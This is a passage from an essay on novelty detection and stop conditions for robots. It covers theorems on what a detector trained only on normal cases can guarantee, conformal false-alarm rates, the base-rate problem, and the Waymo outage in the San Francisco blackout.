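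A critic could reject the principle and say that the choice of measurement is legitimate knowledge. For example, an engineer may record volume because it determines how much fits in a van. That is a reasonable defence of the detector, but the critic has still accepted the premise, since the engineer's view of what matters is part of the baseline.

### A guess about the anomalies

One score that doesn't depend on the units divides the density of normal cases by the density of a "background", a guess at how anomalous cases are distributed. Changing from edges to volumes divides both densities by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same. But the designer has to supply the guess, as Le Lan and Dinh note.

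A detector that uses only density also relies on such a guess, because it gives the same ranking as a ratio with a flat background. For the robot that records edges, this amounts to assuming that strange parcels are equally likely to have any edge length, while for the one that records volumes it amounts to assuming that they are equally likely to have any volume, so most are large. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods rely on the flat assumption without stating it, and that a better-informed guess can improve detection if it is accurate.

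Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They consider a detector that learns from unlabelled data containing both normal cases and anomalies. If a fraction λ of the cases are anomalous, the density of the whole collection is

p_full(x) = (1 − λ) p_normal(x) + λ p_anom(x).

The detector can learn p_full from the data, but many pairs of p_normal and p_anom add up to the same p_full. Without some prior assumption about the anomalies, the detector cannot tell from the data which pair is correct.

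Suppose the delivery robot has made 1,000 trips: 900 were ordinary, 50 gave near-identical readings, and 50 gave readings scattered across the whole scale. The near-identical readings might come from a frozen sensor, in which case the scattered ones are harmless variety. Or they might come from a nightly delivery to the same hospital, and the scattered ones from trips on which something went wrong. Both explanations have λ = 0.05 and predict exactly the same 1,000 records, so more data of the same kind would not decide between them.

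In practice a detector picks one of the stories, often without anybody intending it. Pimentel and colleagues describe a collection with a small dense cluster and some scattered points. A simple model can't follow the cluster's shape, so it would probably give the cluster the higher anomaly score. A more flexible model learns the cluster as normal and flags the scattered points. The model's size therefore acts as a hidden assumption about what anomalies look like.

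They found a similar split between two kinds of detector in experiments on pictures of handwritten digits. In one test the anomalies were 600 zeros, about 1.1% of the collection, that the researchers had randomly mislabelled. After 800 guesses, a network that scored each picture by how badly its label fitted had found nearly 500 of them, while a network that scored each picture by how badly it could copy it had found 30. In another test the anomalies were digits that a weak classifier had misread, and the copying network did well while the label network did worse. Both networks did well on both kinds of anomaly once a layer on top could learn from an expert, who supplied the missing assumption by judging the ten most suspicious cases at a time.

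This argument applies to unlabelled mixtures. If somebody has checked that every case in the baseline is normal, the detector can learn p_normal directly, and the frozen-sensor puzzle no longer arises. But whoever checked the baseline had to decide whether fifty identical trips were normal, and Ruff and colleagues say that such checked collections are rare. A checked baseline also doesn't show where anomalies are likely to lie, which limits the guarantees possible for any detector trained only on normal cases.

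### Can nature choose the features?

The best reply to Goodman and Fodor is that some properties are more fundamental than others. Mass, temperature and charge appear in the laws of physics, unlike "took place on a Tuesday or passed a bakery". Metaphysicians call these fundamental properties "sparse", and Blumson describes a conception of similarity on which only sparse properties count. The ugly duckling theorem doesn't apply to this conception, because the proof assumes that every possible set of objects counts equally. On this view, a detector that uses physical measurements gets its features from the world rather than from anyone's interests.

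This is a good answer to fridgeons, and it works well where engineers understand the physics. A pump's normal temperature and pressure follow from how the pump works. But physics doesn't determine whether to use edge, area or volume, which are all legitimate quantities. It also doesn't determine the context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an average daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic.

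Even a single physical scale may not settle how alike two things are. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but Goodman doubted that this makes it more like the D. He accepted that psychologists can build a stable measure of likeness between, say, colours by having people compare samples in a laboratory. But he thought that in doing so they create a standard rather than discover one, and that this standard does not determine how to weigh colour against other properties.

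Many stop conditions also involve categories from outside physics, such as police cordons, funerals and private property. For these, the designer needs to know which categories are natural in the social sciences or in everyday life. In the blog post *Martians and the Gruesome* (2007), a philosopher who signs as Brian calls a similar question about sciences other than physics perhaps the most pressing in all of philosophy, and thinks that nobody has even the beginning of an answer. A designer can still write down "police cordon" without a theory of natural categories, but has no general rule for picking out the useful categories before anybody has thought of them.

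A prior view of what is relevant can also come from evolution. An animal that could not tell a tiger from a bush would leave few descendants, so the features that human perception picks out are probably not arbitrary. People see a white cat as a cat, but Ruff and colleagues show one whose raw pixels are closer to a dog's than to those of the other cats. They conclude that a detector meant to pick out the dog needs features such as whiskers and slit pupils, which are hard to learn without labels.

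If evolution supplied the features, they didn't come from another detector, which weakens the claim that the regress is endless. The features still depend on relevance, because natural selection kept the distinctions that mattered to survival. They can also be wrong for a new purpose. Humans can't sense carbon monoxide, so a robot limited to human senses would enter a garage full of it without raising an alarm.

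### Building the norm after the event

In *Norm Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed that people judge whether an event is normal against a standard they form in response to it, challenging the assumption that they consult expectations they already hold. The event evokes memories of similar events, and sometimes imagined alternatives, which together form the norm. An event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come to mind easily.

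In one of their examples, a guest at the next table in a restaurant tastes the soup and winces, and then another guest tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry. An observer need not have predicted the second reaction to find it unsurprising, because it brings the first to mind and the two make sense together. In another example, an observer knows that Marty loved his aunt and tends to show his feelings. The observer may be surprised when Marty doesn't cry at her funeral, even though he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. A baseline that held only the frequency of crying would not produce that surprise.

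If Kahneman and Miller are right, a person can recognise something as strange without a stored model of the normal case. A robot might do the same by keeping records of its past trips and comparing each new street with the ones it retrieves. That would also help with the problem that defeated Dennett's robot R2D1, which had to examine every irrelevant fact in order to ignore it. Kahneman and Miller suggest that a single event may activate perhaps half a dozen memories or fewer, and the rest need no inspection.

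Some novelty detectors already work like this. The toy detector, for example, stores its three past trips but no summary of what streets are like. It can find the nearest trip only because the designers had already chosen noise and crowding as the features. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, endorse the view that virtually all detection methods rely on a model of normal patterns, even when the model is implicit. The toy detector's model is the stored trips and the rule for retrieving them.

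Human memory needs a retrieval rule too. According to Kahneman and Miller, an event mostly evokes cases that share its "immutable" features, the ones people hold fixed when they imagine how things might have been different. An experiment by Paul Slovic, which they report, suggests that these features can strongly affect judgment. One group rated the attractiveness of a 7/36 chance to win $9 at an average of 9.4 on a 20-point scale. Another group rated the same bet with an added 29/36 chance of losing five cents, and gave this plainly worse bet an average of 14.4. Kahneman and Miller think the possible loss made people compare the bet with other risky bets, among which it looks excellent, while the bet without a loss reminded people of other chances to win, among which $9 is an ordinary prize.

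The evidence supports the wider theory's claim that people compare events with normal alternatives, but it is weaker on whether they build the norm afterwards. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, that reproduced the finding that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows unusual behaviour than when it follows routine. This doesn't establish that people build the norm afterwards, since somebody with a stored idea of the routine could feel the same regret. Kahneman and Miller themselves allow that people sometimes have definite expectations in advance, and that the mind probably stores a summary of norms it uses often.

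Evocation can count as a judgement of relevance only if a judgement need not be deliberate. Kahneman and Miller describe a fast process in which memories become active together, mostly outside awareness. But like a judgement of relevance, evocation selects a few cases for comparison and leaves out the rest, and its selection varies with the task. For example, asking about a woman's income brings to mind people whose incomes vary more widely than if the question had been about her education. Evocation can also select badly, as the five-cent loss shows.

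In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) ask how a mind that doesn't know in advance what will be relevant can still have better than arbitrary expectations about it. They concede that their theory of relevance doesn't solve the frame problem as Fodor defined it, though they think his version deserves less respect than it gets. One possible answer is that a lifetime of experience has linked some memories and not others, so the mind doesn't have to judge the connections again each time. A robot would need some substitute for that experience.

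## What can a detector that has seen only normal cases guarantee?

A detector trained only on normal cases can guarantee a low rate of false alarms on further cases from the same source, but it cannot also guarantee a low rate of misses unless its designers assume something about where the dangerous cases lie. Mathematicians and statisticians have proved this in several forms. The result is relevant to the regress argument because the assumption is a judgement, made in advance, about which departures from normal matter.

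### Learning from normal cases alone

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant remarked that it may be reasonable to discuss how elephants' attributes are distributed, but that one may prefer not to do so for non-elephants. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark to introduce the problem of learning from positive examples only. For a novelty detector, the positive examples are the normal cases.

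The designer starts with a hypothesis class, here a set of possible normal regions, such as all rectangles. One region in the class is the true one, and every case outside it is abnormal. The learner receives a random sample of normal cases and outputs a region. It then classifies a mix of normal and abnormal cases in unknown proportion, and its error is the share it gets wrong. A class is learnable if, for any error bound and confidence level the designer chooses, some sample size keeps the error within that bound with that confidence, whichever region is the true one and however the cases are distributed.

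The learner can be certain that a new case is normal only if every region that contains the sample also contains that case. Ben-David and colleagues call the overlap of these regions the closure. Outside the closure, the regions differ in which cases they contain, and some detectors use these differences directly. A learner that accepts only cases in the closure as normal never misses an abnormal case, because the true region is one of the overlapping regions and therefore contains the whole closure. But it raises many false alarms if the closure is much smaller than the true region.

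In words, the theorem is that a class is learnable exactly when overlapping its regions does not produce an unlimited variety of shapes. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class "shatters" a set of points if, for every subset of them, some region in the class contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. Let H be the class, and let H∩ be the class of all intersections of finitely many regions from H. Then

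H is learnable from normal cases alone if and only if VCdim(H∩) < ∞,

provided that the learner may answer with a region outside H. The result goes back to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus and has since become a textbook exercise.

### A box that works

Suppose that the delivery robot's normal trips fill a rectangle on a plot of noise against crowding. The overlap of two rectangles is another rectangle, so intersections add no new shapes. The VC dimension is 4, because rectangles can pick out any subset of four points arranged like the points of a compass, but a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of any five points contains all five. The theorem therefore applies, and the closure is the tightest box around the training cases. For the three past trips at (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4), the box runs from 2 to 4 on both scales. The police operation at (9, 4) lies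 outside the box, so the detector raises an alarm.

Three trips are too few to keep false alarms down, but we can calculate how many would be enough. Suppose the operator wants at most 1% of normal trips to fall outside the box. Picture a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, each containing 0.25% of normal trips. If at least one training trip falls in each strip, the tightest box leaves out at most 4 × 0.25% = 1% of normal trips. The chance that none of 1,800 training trips falls in a given strip is 0.9975¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 1.1%, so the chance that at least one of the four strips is empty is no more than 4.4%. With 1,800 trips, the operator can therefore be at least 95% sure of a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, with no misses. With a thousand features instead of two, the box has 2,000 faces, and the operator needs about 2.1 million trips by the same argument.

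All this depends on the dangerous trips lying outside the rectangle. The wet cement at (3, 3) was inside, so the detector would miss it no matter how many trips the robot had made.

### A circle that defeats every detector

A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, and a learner that sees both normal and abnormal cases can learn them easily. But their intersections include polygons with any number of corners. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest, so the intersections have infinite VC dimension, and no learner can learn half-planes from normal cases alone.

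For example, suppose a robot patrols a circular path of 1,000 paving slabs, one of which is loose. A straight line can separate any single slab from the other 999, so wherever the loose slab is, the sound ones all lie in a half-plane that excludes it. In training, the robot crosses 50 slabs, all sound. The closure is the polygon with those 50 slabs at its corners, and it contains none of the others. The detector must still classify the other 950 slabs, of which 949 are sound.

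| Rule | Sound slabs that raise an alarm | Chance of catching the loose slab |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every unseen slab | 95% | 100% |
| Flag a random half of them | 47.5% | 50% |
| Flag a random tenth of them | 9.5% | 10% |
| Flag none | 0% | 0% |

If the loose slab is equally likely to be any of the 950, no other rule does better on average, because the 50 sound slabs give no information about which of the others is loose. Longer training reduces false alarms only in proportion to the number of extra slabs crossed. To get false alarms down to 1% without missing the loose slab, the robot would have to cross about 990 slabs, or about 990,000 on a path of a million. No fixed sample size works for every path, which is why the class is not learnable.

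Even if only one slab in a thousand is loose, the theory allows the robot to meet it on half of its trips once it is in service, for instance because its new route starts there. Somebody who labelled ten such trips as safe or unsafe would almost certainly find the problem, since the chance that all ten avoided the slab is 1 in 1,024. The difficulty therefore comes from the missing labels rather than from the rarity of the danger. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, note that the impossibility persists even when normal cases are guaranteed to make up at least a fixed share of the total.

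### When the rule must come from an approved list

Sometimes a detector must use a region from the class itself, perhaps because an inspector approves only rules of a certain form. For decades nobody knew exactly which classes remain learnable under this restriction, until Ben-David and colleagues settled the question in June 2026.

In an example modelled on one of theirs, a depot is always safe, and exactly one of two streets, Left and Right, is safe.

 

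The class then has two regions, {depot, Left} and {depot, Right}. If every training trip was at the depot, an unrestricted detector can output {depot} and raise an alarm in both streets. It will seldom stop a normal trip, because the robot would probably have visited the safe street in training if normal trips often went there. A restricted detector has to treat one of the two streets as normal, and trips to the depot, however many, don't show which one it should be.

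Random choice can help if there are enough streets. Suppose there are unlimited streets and only one is safe. The restricted detector can declare the depot normal, along with one street picked at random from a million. The chance that it picks any particular dangerous street is then at most one in a million. Ben-David and colleagues turned this idea into a general condition. For any tolerance η, there must be a list of permitted regions, all containing the training cases, such that no case outside the closure lies in more than a share η of them. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the training cases. A class is learnable under the restriction exactly when it meets this condition and has a finite VC dimension. Random choice doesn't help on the circular path, because the detector has to declare nearly all the unseen slabs normal there to avoid false alarms, instead of adding just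 one street.

### Every test favours some directions

These theorems treat a case as either inside or outside a region, but real readings vary by chance. Statisticians use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether readings fit a stated distribution, and when they don't know what kind of departure to expect, they often choose a test meant to detect any kind. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every test has a high chance of detecting departures in only a finite number of directions, which depend on the test. In other directions, it raises an alarm hardly more often than when nothing has changed.

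The proof shows that power is limited in total. Let α be the false-alarm rate, and let βᵢ be the power against a departure of size K in direction i, where the directions are at right angles to one another and K is in standard deviations. Then

Σ (βᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of directions, so a test that gains power in some directions has less available for the others.

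Suppose a robot has 1,000 sensors whose normal readings are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A fault raises one sensor's reading by 2. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A detector that monitors only the faulty sensor catches the fault 64% of the time. But no detector can reach a power of 50% for more than 12 of the 1,000 sensors, because each of those sensors adds at least 0.45², or about 0.2, to a total that cannot exceed 2.55. Averaged over all the sensors, the detector's power cannot exceed about 10%, twice its false-alarm rate.

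The limit weakens quickly as departures from normal get larger. If a detector raises an alarm whenever any sensor is more than 4.05 standard deviations from normal, its false-alarm rate is 5%. It catches only about 7% of faults that shift a sensor by 2 standard deviations, but about 98% of those that shift one by 6, whichever sensor is affected. Janssen's theorem is therefore a problem for detecting subtle dangers, but much less of a problem for detecting flashbangs. With larger batches of readings, a test can detect smaller departures, but the same limit then applies at that smaller scale.

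The popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, is roughly most sensitive to shifts in the median. *On the lack of power of omnibus specification tests* (2009) reports a similar result for tests that economists use to check their models. Tests designed to work against every alternative have substantial power against small departures only in a finite-dimensional space, and the researcher usually doesn't know which space that is. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures the tests in their software detect best, and to choose a test that fits the experiment's priorities. This advice is close to the regress argument's second premise, that setting a baseline requires choosing which features are relevant.

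### When is out-of-distribution detection learnable?

Detectors built on neural networks usually learn the normal distribution from examples instead of being given it. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) define success for such a detector as approaching the lowest error available in its hypothesis class as the number of normal examples grows, for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions in some family. They proved that if the family contains all possible pairs, no algorithm can do this for any hypothesis class that offers a real choice between normal and abnormal.

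One reason is that normal and abnormal cases can overlap. Suppose that a loud bang occurs on every dangerous trip but also on 10% of normal ones, because of roadworks, and that nothing else distinguishes them. If a share π of all trips is dangerous, stopping at every bang gives an error rate of 0.1(1 − π), while ignoring bangs gives an error rate of π. Stopping is better only when more than one trip in eleven is dangerous. A detector that has seen only normal trips has no information about π, so it cannot determine which rule is better.

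Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail even when normal and abnormal cases never overlap and the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. They conjectured that a finite VC dimension would suffice if some rule in the class made no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a class of VC dimension 1 in which each normal region is an interval with one point missing. They also showed that no learning rule can keep its expected error below π(1 − π) on every pair of normal and abnormal distributions without overlap, where π is the share of abnormal cases. If half of the cases are abnormal, this bound is 25%.

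The positive results all add a condition. For rules based on standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues found that when normal and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The path of 1,000 slabs meets this condition, because the robot could in principle cross them all. A digital camera meets it too, but a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, so meeting the condition helps little in practice.

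A more useful condition is that every abnormal case is more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector can then raise an alarm for any case farther than τ from every training case. It never misses an abnormal case, and as training cases accumulate, it accepts more of the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this works, and that a fixed number of training cases is enough if the designer also knows a limit on the size of the normal region. Without such a limit, the number depends on the unknown distribution, so the operator cannot know when the robot has made enough trips. The designer also has to know τ beforehand, in features where distance is meaningful.

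Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to the AUROC and found similar obstacles. They report that detection is learnable when the abnormal pictures differ clearly from the normal ones in both subject and style. Whether it is learnable when the two kinds resemble each other is still an open question. Both papers conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere and need different algorithms for different situations.

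### A false-alarm rate for any score

The best reply to these results comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into error rates by ranking them. It works with any score and needs no model of the anomalies. The designer sets aside n normal cases for calibration and scores them. For each new case the detector computes

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where k is the number of calibration cases that score at least as high as the new one. It raises an alarm when p is at or below the false-alarm rate that the operator has chosen.

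With 999 calibration cases and a rate of 1%, p is (1 + k)/1,000, so the detector raises an alarm when k is 9 or less, meaning the new case ranks in the top ten of the thousand. If the new case is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance of an alarm is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) calls the result folklore, since it follows directly from the assumption that the cases are interchangeable.

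This answers half of the practical dilemma, because an operator who can tolerate one needless stop in a hundred ordinary trips can have that rate. But the argument would work equally well for a detector that gave each trip a random score between 0 and 1. That detector would stop on 1% of normal trips, but it would also stop at only 1% of police operations, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Conformal prediction guarantees the false-alarm rate, while the detection rate depends entirely on the score, which somebody has to choose. On the circular path, no choice of score would help, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch the loose slab only about 1% of the time.

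The guarantee also has three limits. First, the 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 999 cases, the long-run false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Second, the 1% is an average over kinds of trip. If 5% of normal trips take place in the rain and all the false alarms occur on those, the robot stops on 20% of its rainy trips while the overall rate is still 1%. Third, the guarantee covers only cases that come from the same source as the calibration set. A kind of street market that the robot has never encountered may be harmless, but it doesn't come from that source, so the 1% does not apply to it.

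### Has the baseline drifted, or have outliers arrived?

Normal cases also change over time, so an old calibration set stops representing them. In Balachandran's experiments across 96 combinations of images, text and documents, detectors calibrated on their training data for a 10% false-alarm rate had an actual rate of 19.4%. Recalibrating on recent cases is an obvious remedy, but without labels for those cases, the detector cannot distinguish drift in the normal cases from the arrival of abnormal ones.

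Balachandran proved this by constructing two worlds that produce identical data. Suppose that 10% of normal trips used to score above the threshold and cause false alarms, and consider the next 10,000 trips. In the world with outliers, 9,500 are normal trips of the usual kind, and 950 of them score above the old threshold. The other 500 are dangerous, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the 950, so 1,450 trips score above the threshold in total. In the world with drift, all 10,000 trips are normal, but the same 1,450 score above the threshold because the streets have become noisier.

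A detector without labels receives the same scores in both worlds, so it must treat them in the same way. To keep false alarms at 10% in the world with drift, it may stop only the 1,000 highest-scoring trips. In the world with outliers, the dangerous trips are spread evenly among the 1,450, so the same rule catches only 1,000/1,450 of them, or 69%. In general, if α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π the share of outliers, the detector catches at most

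α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the outliers. With the same 5% of outliers and a permitted rate of 1%, this falls to 17%. Somebody who could label the trips would keep the old threshold in the world with outliers and catch all 500 dangerous trips, and would raise it in the world with drift.

This resembles the puzzle of the frozen sensor, but it arises even when somebody has checked the original baseline, because the checking stops when the robot goes into service. Balachandran's recalibration method gives priority to limiting false alarms. Where drift had raised the false alarm rate, the method lowered it to an average of 4.2%, against a limit of 10%, and typically kept about two thirds of the detections that a threshold set with labels would have made. Detectors that updated themselves without safeguards did worse. One kind stored the most suspicious new cases as examples of outliers. When real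 outliers were uncommon and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were normal cases, and the AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates.

### How usual is the worst case?

An impossibility theorem of this kind rules out a guarantee for every possible arrangement of dangers, but it doesn't imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular street. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have favourable properties that the theorems don't assume. Balachandran notes that his 69% is a worst-case ceiling, and that a detector can do better when outliers don't resemble the highest-scoring normal cases.

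Mild conditions can change the answer. Ben-David and colleagues report that Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis found a way to learn every class with a finite VC dimension, half-planes included, from normal cases alone when the distribution is smooth enough. The path of slabs also becomes easier if the designer knows, for example, that damage always spreads over at least 30 neighbouring slabs. Any gap of fewer than 30 unseen slabs between two sound ones must then be sound, and the robot needs to raise alarms only in gaps of 30 or more. If it had seen 50 slabs spread fairly evenly around the path, there would be few such gaps or none.

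The assumption about damage covers loose slabs in places that nobody has listed, which is what designers want from a detector. But it comes from knowledge of how pavements fail. The 50 sound slabs are equally consistent with a single loose slab, so analyzing them cannot confirm the assumption. Balachandran likewise points out that, without labels, nobody can verify the condition his method relies on. If somebody is trying to get past the detector, the worst case may be the usual one, because an attacker will look for it.

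The theorems also use the generous standard of the image tests. They count an alarm at any case outside the normal region as correct, even at a harmless street market. Only measurements can show how often such harmless novelties turn up on streets.

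## Do detectors that ignore relevance flood people with alarms?

A detector with low error rates will still raise mostly false alarms if dangerous novelties are rare enough. Suppose a delivery robot checks its surroundings every ten seconds, and a dangerous novelty is present at one check in 100,000. The detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other checks. In 100,000 checks, or about 280 hours of driving, the operator can expect about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones.

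A company with 500 such robots, each working ten hours a day, would receive about 18,000 false alarms a day and 18 real ones. If each false alarm took thirty seconds to check, staff would spend 150 hours a day checking them.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Let p be the share of steps that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

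When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how f compares with p. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000.

The table shows how many dangerous steps the detector still catches as the operator raises the threshold to lower that rate, assuming the scores of normal and dangerous steps follow bell curves with the same spread.

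| False-alarm rate | Dangerous steps caught | False alarms per 100,000 steps | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 65% | 1 | 39% |

This detector has an AUROC of about 0.9995. The best image-test score mentioned earlier was 0.91. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with that score catches a third of the dangerous steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and fewer than one in a hundred at 0.001%. Conformal prediction could guarantee the 0.001% rate in the last row, but it would need at least 99,999 calibration cases.

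A designer can also set the threshold by limiting misses. Creighton (2018) reports in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* that Dietterich's group found a way to set a threshold that, with high probability, catches a chosen share of novel objects, such as 99%. The method needs a representative sample of unlabelled cases and an estimate of the share that are novel, and that estimate must not be too low. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. The sample is also hard to use when novelties are rare. In 100,000 steps, one dangerous novelty adds a single alarm to about 1,000 false ones, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 30 in either direction.

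People often interpret a test result without considering how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this to software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 come from an intrusion. If the software flags all of these and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one per 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

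He had no experimental data on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often. Some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, but in one large evaluation such detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Designers of stop conditions face the same choice between a list that misses new dangers and a detector that raises too many alarms. However, Axelsson found only one well-founded study of anomaly detectors' performance, and he stressed that nobody had proved they could not meet the standard. The tests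 also date from the 1990s, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products, although the arithmetic is the same.

When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector looks for the right thing. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A list of stop conditions would also produce many false alarms for rare dangers if the robot recognised the listed conditions with the same error rates. To support the fifth premise of the regress argument, its defenders need to show that ignoring what matters causes a substantial share of the false alarms.

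### Noise and harmless novelties

Some false alarms happen by chance, as when sunlight hits a camera at a bad angle. Others happen because the robot has met something that really is new but doesn't call for a stop, such as its first street market. A second look removes many of the chance alarms, but it doesn't remove the alarm about the street market.

Suppose all the false alarms come from random errors that are independent from one reading to the next. If the robot takes three readings in quick succession and raises an alarm only when all three exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to one in a million, while the detection rate falls only from 99% to 97%. About nine alarms in ten are then real. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, since the sun barely moves between readings, but engineers have many ways to reduce noise.

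Now suppose that one step in 1,000 also presents a harmless novelty, and that these novelties score as high as the dangerous ones. Taking more readings won't remove the alarms they cause, and the operator gets almost 100 of these for each alarm about a real danger. Better sensors may make this worse, because they register more of the harmless differences between streets.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, give a precise way to separate novelty from importance. They count a situation as novel if it differs by more than a threshold from everything the agent has experienced. They then measure "regret", which for an action a taken on an observation x is

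R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*),

where ℓ is the loss and a* is the best action available. If a novelty causes almost no regret, they call it a managed novelty. The street market is one, provided that the robot drives past it without trouble.

Boult and colleagues call a novelty a "nuisance novelty" when the regret calculated with full knowledge of the world differs significantly from the regret calculated from the observations alone. Wet cement that the robot's sensors don't register fits this definition, though the market does not. Somebody who knew about the cement would have stopped, but driving on was the best choice given the sensor readings. A nuisance novelty can therefore be dangerous. Boult and colleagues warn that tests of how agents handle novelty must avoid such cases or allow for them.

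The researchers tested the theory on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They gave the agent a fixed model of the cart's physics, changed the physics, and measured how far its predictions were off. Changing the strength of the agent's pushes and adding a steady sideways force both made the predictions worse. The sideways force also affected how well the agent balanced the pole, but to the researchers' surprise, reasonable changes in the strength of the pushes didn't. A detector that scored prediction error would have raised alarms about both changes.

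This is good evidence that novelty and importance don't always go together, even in a very simple world and with a measure of difference that the researchers had designed with the task in mind. It is less helpful to somebody building a detector, because regret scores an action the agent has already taken, and only somebody with access to the true state of the world can calculate the full version. Boult and colleagues come close to the argument's third premise when they say that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known, and advise caution about defining in advance what matters to a task.

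The noisy TV problem is an extreme case of harmless novelty. Researchers sometimes train an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it cannot predict. In a maze, this works well until the agent finds a television that shows random images. Every image is new, so the agent can stay in front of the screen collecting rewards instead of exploring the rest of the maze. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because the images have no pattern to learn and there are too many to memorize. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white squares can show about 10³⁰ different images.

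A delivery robot that scored prediction error would have the same trouble beside a flickering video billboard. Its designers could teach it to expect unpredictable pictures on screens and leave those pictures out of the score. But if the billboard then displayed an order to evacuate the street, the robot would ignore the order.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars were already programmed to treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops, but they sometimes waited and asked a remote worker to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated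 spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at dark crossings for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of a kind the regulator defines as lasting two minutes or more, with the car unable to proceed without outside help. Many of these may have been unrelated to the requests. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour, and Axios reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

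Waymo describes the requests as a cautious way to handle uncertainty and doesn't mention a novelty detector. But the machine stopped and a person decided, which is how many designers want novelty alarms to work.

An invented example shows how suddenly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and 20 workers each answer one request a minute. The cars send about 13 requests a minute and the workers can handle 20, so nobody waits long. Then the power goes out, and each car needs help three times as often, once every 20 minutes. If all 800 cars were driving, they would send 40 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 400 cars are driving, which send the 20 requests a minute that the workers can answer. The other half of the fleet is stopped in the road, with each car waiting about 20 minutes for help.

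The earlier arithmetic used a steady average rate of alarms, but a novelty that affects a whole city sets them off at the same time. A detector that meets its 1% target over a year may still raise most of its false alarms on one Saturday evening.

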